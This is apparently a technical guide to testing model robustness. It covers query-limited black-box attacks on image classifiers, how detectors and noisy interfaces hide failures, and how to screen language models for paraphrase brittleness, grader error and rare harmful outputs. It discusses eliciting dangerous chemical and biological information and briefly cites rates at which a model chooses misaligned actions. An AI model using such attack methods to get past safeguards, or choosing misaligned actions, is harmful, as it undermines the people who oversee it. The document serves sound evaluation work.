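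$$\hat S(q)=\prod_{t\le q}\Big(1-\frac{d_t}{n_t}\Big),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of images still under search at query $t$ and $d_t$ is the number that break at that query. It assumes that the reason for stopping early had nothing to do with how close an image was to failing. A tester who gives up on images with stubbornly high margins violates that assumption, and the curve then comes out too low.

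**Averages over successes.** The search succeeded against the retrained classifier on 58 of the 200 images, taking 220 queries each on average. Counting the other 142 images as 1,000 queries each raises the average to about 774, which is still too low because those images would have needed more. The median over all 200 images is more than 1,000, since the search succeeded on fewer than half of them.

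With real attacks, as with the invented searches A and B, an average over successes can penalise the search that breaks more images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 model with an ℓ2 limit of 5, SimBA averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images, and Square Attack failed on 7.1%. On the images that all the tested attacks broke, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of about 3,970 for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack.

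When a tester compares models, a hardened model can have a lower average number of queries per success than the original, because the search now succeeds only on the images that are easiest to attack.

### An upper limit of 76%, and no lower limit

The tested images are a random sample, and each one either survives a 1,000-query search or doesn't. The number of survivors therefore follows a binomial distribution with probability $S(1000)$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which 142 or fewer survivors would have had only a 5% chance:

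$$\sum_{j=0}^{142}\binom{200}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{200-j}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx 0.763.$$

Robust accuracy can't exceed the fraction that survives a search, so among correctly classified images

$$\mathrm{RA}\le S(1000)\le 76\%$$

with 95% confidence. The first inequality is certain, and all of the statistical uncertainty is in the second.

This is enough to reject some claims. If the retrained classifier labels 90% of unperturbed images correctly, the upper limit on its robust accuracy over all images is 0.9 × 76%, or about 68%. A developer who claimed a robust accuracy of at least 70% at this perturbation limit would be wrong, and the tester could show this without access to the weights.

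The data give no matching lower limit on robust accuracy above zero. Suppose that on one model, 71% of images are truly robust and the search finds every misclassification that exists. On another, every image has a misclassification within the limit, so robust accuracy is zero, but on 71% of images this search needs more than 1,000 queries to find it. The two models produce the same data with the same probabilities, so no statistical method can distinguish them from those data. Testing more images wouldn't help, because it only makes the estimate of $S(1000)$ more precise.

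To get a positive lower limit, the tester has to assume something about the search. Let $\beta$ be the share of non-robust images that it breaks within the cap. Then $1-S=\beta(1-\mathrm{RA})$, which gives

$$\mathrm{RA}=1-\frac{1-S}{\beta}=1-\frac{0.29}{\beta}.$$

If the search catches 90% of the non-robust images, robust accuracy is about 68%. If it catches half, robust accuracy is 42%, and if it catches 29%, robust accuracy is zero. The screen provides no information about $\beta$, the fraction of non-robust images that the search catches. A tester can measure $\beta$ on another model that has been through a stronger attack, but $\beta$ varies enormously between models.

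### Stuck searches and flat curves

Even when the curve really does go flat, with no new failures over several doublings of the query budget, the search may have gotten stuck before finding every failure.

Square Attack rejects every proposal once no single square lowers the margin, even if two changes made together would cause a misclassification. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of the attack, which draws a separate sign for every pixel, reaches a point where the slope is almost zero if given enough steps. Their proof assumes a smooth function and no limit on the perturbation, and the model can easily still be right at such a point.

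The version people run in practice uses one sign per colour channel across the whole square, which violates a key assumption of the proof. In a checkerboard pattern of small increases and decreases, any 2×2 square covers two cells of each kind, so raising or lowering the whole square does not move the image in the direction of that pattern. If the margin falls only in that direction, a search with 2×2 squares cannot detect the decrease.

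The noise sweep's zero-failure bound requires independent draws from one distribution, but a search chooses each query based on earlier answers. A search that finds no failure in 1,000 queries therefore does not show that the error rate is below 0.3%. A stuck search may spend its last 700 queries on near-copies of one image, which provide almost no evidence about the rest of the allowed region.

Whole runs with fresh seeds are independent, so if $r$ runs on one image all fail, the chance that another run of the same search would succeed is at most $1-0.05^{1/r}$, with 95% confidence. That limit is 45% for five runs and 9.5% for 30. It applies only to that search with that query cap.

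To help decide which survivors should get more queries, the tester should log each one's final margin and the number of changes accepted in the last few hundred queries. If the margin was still falling at the cap, the search was unfinished and more queries may well be enough. If the search had accepted nothing for hundreds of queries, a new seed or a different search is probably a better use of further queries. Restarts can achieve a lot when queries are plentiful. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, on an adversarially trained MNIST model with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The surviving fraction was 88.25%, almost equal to the best white-box result of 88.13%. But their test allowed up to a million queries per image, a thousand times the cap in the invented screen.

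Running the search once at a limit so large that the model has to fail is also a useful check. For the invented classifier, an ℓ2 limit of 28 is enough to turn any image plain grey, since that takes at most $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx 27.7$. The classifier gives the grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can't be robust on more than 10% of images. If the search leaves 60% correctly classified at that limit, the search or its code is faulty.

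### One model, four searches

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran four searches on one model, each with 10,000 queries per image, and the results supported opposite conclusions. The model was an MNIST digit classifier adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, but the searches used ℓ2 perturbations.

| Search | Surviving at ℓ2 limit 2.0 | At 2.5 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
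| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.5, a tester who ran only SignHunter would have reported a very robust model, while one who ran only Square Attack would have reported almost no robustness. The second tester would have been right, because Square Attack's 2.4% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy regardless of how the other searches did. At least 97.6% of the images were therefore not robust, and SignHunter broke at most 5.1%, so its $\beta$ on this model was at most about 0.05.

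More queries would hardly have helped SignHunter. Its ℓ2 version must change all 784 pixels by the same amount, which at a limit of 2.5 is only 2.5/28, or about 0.09. Every perturbation it can try is therefore well inside the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, where even the best white-box attack left 88% of images correctly classified.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced Square Attack, so the rival attacks may have been set up poorly. However, SimBA and Bandits were tuned with a grid search, while Square Attack was run once with its usual setting. Any remaining bias could make the rivals look weaker than they are, but it couldn't explain Square Attack's own failures.

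Raising the perturbation limit from 2.0 to 3.0 lowered SignHunter's surviving fraction by only two percentage points. Since a 50% higher limit made so little difference, the search is probably not using the larger perturbations available to it.

A tester can't avoid this problem by picking the search that did best on another model. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked networks trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that encourages a network to give similar scores to different images. On the MNIST version, 62.1% of images survived SignHunter and 33.3% survived Bandits. On the CIFAR-10 version the order was reversed, with 0.1% surviving SignHunter and 14.3% surviving Bandits. For Square Attack, the figures were 6.1% on MNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10.

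### Adversarially trained ImageNet models

Square Attack can also miss many misclassifications. Djilani and colleagues ran it on adversarially trained ImageNet models much as a quick screen would, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, 1,000 queries per image and no restarts. They also ran SignFlip, a label-only attack, with the same cap, and compared both with AutoAttack. The table gives the attack success rates.

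| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Square Attack ÷ AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 0.37 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 0.35 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 0.32 |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 0.32 |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 0.33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 0.33 |

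On the ResNet-50, about 84% of images would have survived the quick search, but only about 56% survived AutoAttack. The ratio in the last column is a rough ceiling on $\beta$, since AutoAttack doesn't find every misclassification either. If $\beta$ were 0.37 in the invented screen, a surviving fraction of 71% would mean a robust accuracy of about 22%. The models, images and limits in the table are quite different from the invented ones, so 22% is not an estimate, but it does make a robust accuracy close to 71% look optimistic.

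The quick search put the seven models in the same order as AutoAttack, so it ranked them better than its success rates suggest. But the four strongest models are only 0.34 points apart under Square Attack, and a screen of 200 images can't detect a difference that small.

Djilani and colleagues also gave two other attacks four times their usual budget on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The success rate of TREMBA, which searches a small space of perturbations learned from substitute models, rose from 3.56% to 5.24%. That of BASES, which blends ten substitutes and adjusts their weights according to the target's answers, fell from 2.83% to 2.56%. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the attacks had not failed for lack of budget, which seems right. But AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images at the same limit, so there were many more misclassifications to find, and the extra budget made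 little difference because of what these attacks search. When the researchers gave BASES adversarially trained substitutes instead of ordinary ones, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

They take their results as evidence that adversarial training is an effective baseline defence for systems that outsiders can reach only through an interface. The results are good evidence of this when outsiders are limited to these attacks and budgets, but the AutoAttack column is the relevant one for a claim about every perturbation.

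### Can theory supply a safe number of queries?

A failed search would be easier to interpret if we knew how many queries it needed to support a definite conclusion. The closest theoretical work, *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020), is about how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as someone who knows the whole model.

Their attacker is in some ways very strong. In a task with two non-overlapping classes, it knows the true labelling rule, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The only unknowns are the training examples and any random numbers used in training. Each query returns one label. After $q$ queries, the attacker must commit, with no further queries, to a rule that assigns every possible input a perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε. The attack succeeds if this rule causes errors on at least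 half as much of the data as the best possible rule would. The *query complexity* is the smallest $q$ with which some attacker succeeds with 99% probability.

The general result follows from counting. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^q$ different sets of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Training could have produced many different classifiers, and any one rule works against only some of them. Let $P^*$ be the largest probability, over the possible outcomes of training, that a single rule works. All the attacker's rules together then succeed with probability at most $2^qP^*$. If the attacker may fail with probability at most $\kappa$, this must be at least $1-\kappa$, and so

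$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{P^*}.$$

Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the *entropy* of the decision boundaries. If training could produce many very different boundaries, no single rule works against most of them, so $P^*$ is small and the attacker needs more queries to identify the real one. The bound grows slowly because it is logarithmic. If no rule works against more than one in a million possible classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound guarantees 1,000 queries only if $P^*$ is below about $10^{-301}$.

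A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke study it on points drawn from two parallel line segments of length $m$, one per class, with $2m$ training examples and perturbations of up to a tenth of the gap between the segments. They prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to $m$. The boundary in each stretch depends only on nearby training examples, so an attacker who learns its shape in one place learns nothing about its shape far away. To succeed under this theorem, the attacker must come within some fixed fraction of the maximum damage, which is a stricter requirement than reaching half of it.

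**Quadratic networks.** The other case is a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, trained to separate two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The learned boundary is an ellipsoid, and because the data look the same from every direction, the attacker doesn't know how the ellipsoid is rotated. The lower bound, proportional to $d$, is proved only for a simplified error region, a single randomly rotated cap of the sphere. It is a conjecture that the trained network is at least as hard to attack.

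A separate proven bound on the number of queries an attack needs applies to learning algorithms that meet certain conditions, and it grows as the error rate on ordinary data falls. In an earlier experiment, a quadratic network in 500 dimensions had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, but perturbations of about 0.18 could cause errors on half the data. With those figures, and with its unknown constant set to a generous 1, the bound guarantees only that an attack needs at least about 64 queries.

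A company cannot use these results to set a safe number of queries per customer. On the same two line segments, if a learning algorithm separates the classes with a straight line, the attacker can locate the boundary with two binary searches, however many training examples there were. The safe number therefore depends on the learning algorithm even for the same task, and nobody has worked it out for a modern image classifier. The bound also assumes that each answer is a single label. Class scores carry much more information per query, so an attacker who can see them might need far fewer queries.

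The theory is even less help in deciding when to stop testing, because a lower bound gives a number of queries that is necessary but may not be enough. If a model's query complexity is high, we should expect a search with a smaller budget to fail, even if the model is fragile on every image.

### Interfaces that hide failures

In the cases so far, the search has received the model's exact outputs. A service may return something else, by accident or as a defence, and the search can then fail even if the model is easy to fool.

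A search can fail because the interface rounds its scores. If scores are reported to two decimal places and most useful squares lower the margin by 0.003, the margin will usually round to the same number before and after a change. Square Attack accepts only strict improvements, so it will reject the change. The problem is worse with a very confident model, whose top score may read 1.00 until shortly before the label flips. The tester can detect the problem by counting how often a proposal leaves the margin exactly unchanged. If this happens on most queries, the tester should ask for more decimal places or switch to a label-only search.

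Some defences add noise to the input of every query or to the network's internal features, and Djilani and colleagues list several that do so specifically to disrupt query-based attacks. Noise disrupts random search because the search compares each new margin with the lowest one so far. Suppose the noise shifts the reported margin with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 proposals that change nothing, the lowest reading will be about 0.125 below the true margin, and the search will keep it as its record. A later square that truly lowers the margin by 0.03 will then usually seem worse than that record. Periodically measuring the current best image again removes the false record but uses extra queries. Sending one image 20 times before the search begins is usually enough to show whether the answers vary at all.

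A search sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Query detectors keep a history of past queries and try to recognise an attack from a series of similar ones. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues overturned claims that several of these defences were completely robust to query-based attacks.

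In a quick screen, a detector can stop the search before the classifier has been properly tested. If the service blocks 90 of 200 searches after a few dozen queries, those 90 images have withstood only a few dozen queries instead of the full 1,000. The tester should log every refusal and report the blocked images separately. If the claim is about the classifier, the owner should turn the detector off for the test. If the claim is about the whole service, the detector should stay on, and the result applies only to attackers who search in the same way.

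## Running the screen on language models

The two-part screen also works on language models, but every part of the image test needs a substitute. Text has no pixels to shift slightly, and a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

| Image screen | Language-model screen |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Typing errors, paraphrases, reordered answer options, changes of format |
| Perturbation limit ε | A written rule for which rewrites count, and a check that their meaning is unchanged |
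| Query-limited search | Repeated attempts at one prompt, or rewording guided by earlier answers |
| Wrong label | A wrong or forbidden answer, according to an answer key, a person or another model |

### Why text has no ε

A norm limit suits images because two images that differ by a small norm nearly always show the same thing. For text, changing only a few characters doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same. Deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" reverses the question, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. Testers can also compare texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, but there is no agreed threshold for similarity, and two very similar texts can still have different correct answers.

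*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) allows a change to a prompt if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. A robustness claim then covers a stated list of rewrites, or a stated program that generates them at random. With a list of 20 rewrites per question, the tester can try every one, whereas it is impossible to try every change within an ℓ2 limit. The result covers only the rewrites on the list.

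The tester should check the rewrites before sending them. If a paraphrase changes the correct answer, a model that answers the new question correctly will look fragile. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions after adding typing errors, splitting or merging words, or deleting common short words. It found five in which the change had damaged crucial information, for instance by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" between two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

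Instructing a model to preserve a prompt's meaning doesn't verify that its rewrites do. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of nearly 54,000 benchmark questions under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. That is too many for anyone to read, but a screen with 100 prompts and ten wordings of each, including the original, has only 900 rewrites, which one person can read in a day or so.

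### How much small changes matter

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models, including two commercial ones from 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, under the worst change of each type. Padding means spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
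|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 was the most robust of these models to padding but next to last for typing errors, so its rank in a test of only one of these would have depended on which the tester chose. Among the six open models in the study, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Pairs of changes reduced accuracy more than single ones, cutting Qwen3-8B's by up to about 45% on one benchmark.

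The typing errors were more frequent than most people's, since the program altered each word with a probability of one half. The researchers also picked the worst change in each group after seeing the results, so chance probably inflates the drops a little. The paraphrases may have had only a small effect because GPT-4o wrote them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language could make some questions easier.

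In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two older 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the net drop can be much smaller than the number of answers that changed. If rewording breaks ten answers in 100 and repairs six, accuracy falls by only four points although 16 results have changed. A screen should therefore report the number of changes in each direction.

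Results in English may not hold in other languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% rate of typing errors lowered the average score of Google's Gemma models from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian and from 45.6 to 41.3 in Hindi. In English the score rose from 56.4 to 57.5. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores overall but barely narrowed the gap between clean and misspelled prompts. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tested six models on French, found that keyboard errors did more harm than the other kinds of variation, and that larger models kept their accuracy better.

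A model can also seem to fail because the scoring software can't read its answer. In an extreme case from *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the software could read only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's outputs on a sentiment benchmark after one kind of paraphrase, but at least 94% after each of three other changes. The tester should count unreadable answers separately and look at a few before blaming the model's understanding.

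### Separating wording from chance

Language models usually draw each answer at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much the answers vary. If a reworded prompt fails once, the new wording may be responsible, or the original might have failed on a second try as well. Let $p_{iv}$ be the probability that prompt $i$ fails in wording $v$, and let $Y$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The total variation in $Y$ splits into

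$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar p_i)+E_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_v(p_{iv})\big]+E_{i,v}\big[p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})\big],$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average over the wordings of prompt $i$. The three terms measure differences between prompts, differences between wordings of one prompt, and chance differences between answers to identical text.

Suppose a prompt has ten wordings, of which five fail 10% of the time and five fail 50% of the time. The average failure rate is 30%, so the variance over all answers is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04 of this, since each wording's failure rate is 0.2 from the average, and chance contributes the other 0.17. With one answer per wording, a tester would see about three failures and seven successes, and could easily attribute all the variation to wording, which accounts for only 19% of the variance.

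Romanou and colleagues found that perturbations account for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They collected one answer per prompt and wording, so these shares include any randomness in the answers and, as they note, are upper bounds. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to random sampling.

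To measure both sources of variation, the tester repeats every wording:

1. Choose the prompts at random, write the rewrites and check their meaning.
2. Send each wording $R$ times, in a random order, each time in a new conversation and at the temperature used in deployment.
3. For each wording, compute the failure rate $\hat p$ and estimate the chance variance as $\frac{R}{R-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Average this over the wordings.
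4. Compute the variance of $\hat p$ across the wordings of each prompt, and subtract the average chance variance divided by $R$.

The subtraction in step 4 is needed because chance also makes the measured rates differ. With ten answers per wording, the observed rates in the invented example would have a variance of about 0.04 + 0.17/10 = 0.057. Testing 100 prompts with ten wordings each and ten repeats per wording takes 10,000 queries.

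*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that takes 40 queries per question instead of the 300 needed to run 30 wordings ten times each. It runs one wording with ten random seeds, then each of the 30 wordings once at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. However, this measures chance variation on only one wording, and in the invented example the result would be 0.09 or 0.25 depending on which wording was chosen. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an earlier study in which accuracy at that setting varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

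If the tester only wants the average failure rate, repeating prompts is a poor use of queries. For $N$ prompts with $K$ answers each, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of the average into a part between prompts, which shrinks as $1/N$, and a part from sampling, which shrinks as $1/(NK)$. New prompts reduce both parts, while repeats reduce only the sampling part. Repeats are still essential for learning how often each prompt fails.

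### Repeated attempts and the average failure rate

A user who gets a refusal or a poor answer can simply ask again. If a prompt fails with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ succeed is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model fails 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is about 39%. A rate that looks negligible in a single-attempt test can matter a lot when people or programs try many times.

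The average failure rate over a set of prompts is not enough to calculate how many of them will fail at least once in repeated attempts. Suppose two invented tests each have 100 prompts and an average failure rate of 0.5% per attempt. In the first, every prompt fails 0.5% of the time, so about 39 of them will fail at least once in 100 attempts each. In the second, one prompt fails half the time and the other 99 never fail, so the number that fail at least once is almost certain to be 1.

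With only the average rate $\bar p$, the tester can give limits for the expected share of the $n$ prompts that fail at least once:

$$\bar p\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The upper limit holds because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply for small $p$ and then flattens, so concentrating the failures in a few prompts lowers the average. For a rate of 0.5% and 100 attempts, the share of prompts that fail at least once can be anywhere from 0.5% to 39%. To narrow this range, the tester has to record the number of failures for each prompt, not just the total.

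Concentrated failures can be more serious than evenly spread ones. If a service receives each of the 100 prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is 39% when the risk is spread evenly and 50% when it all comes from one prompt. Testers should therefore state which probability they are reporting.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing a single-attempt success rate with the rate of at least one success in several attempts is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They also measured the failure probability of each of 100 prompts at different temperatures. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution changed greatly. Real tests can show the same pattern, as *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical methods from the US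 standards agency NIST, illustrates. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a table-reading task and a logic task, but they were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions.

The formula applies only to fresh, independent attempts. In *adaptive testing*, a person or another model rewords the prompt based on earlier answers. A verified failure still counts if the rewording is within the stated rules, but the number of attempts no longer gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because an adaptive search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

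The noise sweep's zero-failure bound still applies if attempts are independent, so a prompt that produces no failures in 100 such attempts may have a failure rate of up to about 3%.

### Grader error

A tester can check an image classifier's label against the correct one, but deciding whether a written answer is harmful takes judgement. Testers often use another language model as the *grader*. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers and all are harmless, the grader will still flag about ten, and the model will appear to have a 1% failure rate.

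Repeated attempts make this much worse. Over 100 attempts at a prompt that never fails, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A screen that counts any flagged answer as a failure would then report that most prompts had failed, even for a perfectly safe model. (This assumes independent false alarms, and a grader that keeps misreading one type of answer will concentrate them on fewer prompts.)

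If the grader's error rates are known, the tester can correct the average. Let $q_1$ be the share of real failures that the grader flags, $q_0$ the share of harmless answers that it passes, and $\hat p$ the share of all answers that it flags. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for this use, gives the true rate as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

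In another invented case, a model fails 0.5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The grader therefore flags 1.445% of all answers, and the formula corrects this to 0.5%. But if the tester believed the false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be negative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that for rare events, false alarms affect the result far more than missed failures do.

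*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled. A few hundred labels aren't enough when failures are rare, because a false-alarm rate of 1% estimated from them is as imprecise as a 1% estimate from 300 noise draws.

Having a person review every flagged answer is better, and it is feasible when there are few. In the invented case, only about 14 of 1,000 answers would need review, and about ten of those would be harmless. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reports a real check of this kind on 300 outputs. The grader had marked 51 as revealing a diagnosis. The human reviewer disagreed with 19 of these, most of which mentioned only symptoms, but found no diagnosis that the grader had missed.

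Graders can miss failures too, so someone should also read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about 18–22% of the known types of defect in a commercial service. On one data set the grader reported no defects, and no formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

Grader error can change which model or test method comes out ahead. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

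Messing measured how much the choice of grader matters, using three graders on 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences between graders made up 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the wording of the graders' instructions made up less than 0.5%. This doesn't contradict the large effects of prompt wording in *Brittlebench*, because Messing held the tested models' answers fixed. His percentages also describe the uncertainty of an average rather than variation between single answers. Using three graders and three sets of instructions, without repeats, cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many grading calls as a single pass. Using five sets of instructions and eight repeats took 120 times as many calls and reduced the error by only another 5%.

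### Forecasting rare failures

A screen may use 1,000 prompts, but a deployed model can receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge the gap by estimating a failure probability for each prompt and extrapolating from the highest ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $n$

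$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-s},$$

and estimates $C$ and $s$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold step in rarity, it is −2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about −1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast failure rate for the riskiest prompts in a set of 100,000 is therefore about 2%, far higher than for any prompt the tester has seen.

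Jones and colleagues tested this on four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, with prompts that asked for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

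The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, much more than the 72% suggests. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts did better on a less hostile task, which was to predict the highest probability, across 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question. The average error in that probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

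Most of these tests need more access than a black-box tester has, because they compute the probability of one fixed harmful text directly from the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) attributes this shortcut to the amount of compute that sampling requires. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that used only sampled answers, with 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku and at least 100 answers to each. The average error was 0.17, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest failure probability would exceed one half. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble the sample, but users who adapt their prompts have every reason to send different ones.

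Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast a different quantity, the share of prompts that fail at least once in many attempts. They assume that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the failure counts of individual prompts. If a share $S(k)$ of prompts survives $k$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $K$ is

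$$S(K)\approx S(k)\,(k/K)^{\alpha}.$$

The parameter α is small when many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero. If 60% of prompts survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3 (both figures are invented), about 30% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to forecast the failure share at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, while a simpler method was off by 12.04 points. They also found that the ranking of test methods can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method caused fewer failures than another on the first attempt but more by the fifteenth.

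The Beta model implies that every prompt fails eventually. This is wrong if some prompts never fail, but a grader with a constant false-alarm rate would make it seem correct, because it would eventually flag every prompt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the model didn't fit data in which some prompts failed on nearly every attempt and many others rarely did. Before extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, a tester can fit the model to the first 20 attempts and check whether it predicts the result at 100.

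## Choosing the white-box follow-up

The search on the retrained image classifier failed to break 142 of 200 images. If the developers hand over the weights, the tester can look for failures that the search missed with 1,000 queries. The best place to start depends on the results of both the noise sweep and the search.

In the table, "many errors" means at least as many as an undefended model of the same kind makes under the same noise. The search "rejects" a model if the 95% upper limit on its surviving fraction is below the required robust accuracy.

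| Noise sweep | Search | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | Rejects the model | No useful robustness | None; return the model with its list of failures |
| Few errors | Rejects the model | Tolerates random changes but not chosen ones | None for a worst-case claim; the noise result may be enough for a sensor-noise claim |
| Many errors | Breaks few images | Stuck search, misleading outputs, or training against another kind of change | A different black-box search and a gradient attack, compared image by image |
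| Few errors | Breaks few images, margins still falling at the cap | Unfinished search | AutoAttack, or more queries if there are no weights |
| Few errors | Breaks few images, margins flat | Real robustness or a stuck search | AutoAttack, then an attack written for this defence |
| Any | Identical queries get different answers | Randomised model | A gradient attack that averages over the randomness |

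The most suspicious result is many errors in noise combined with a failed search, because the broken ImageNet defences described earlier didn't improve accuracy in noise either. This result doesn't prove there is a problem, since the digit classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes produced it too.

### When gradients mislead

Having the weights doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because the gradients may be useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this. A step such as rounding every pixel to one of eight levels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. A classifier with random steps gives a different gradient on each call. A defence that runs an image through a network many times before classifying it can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

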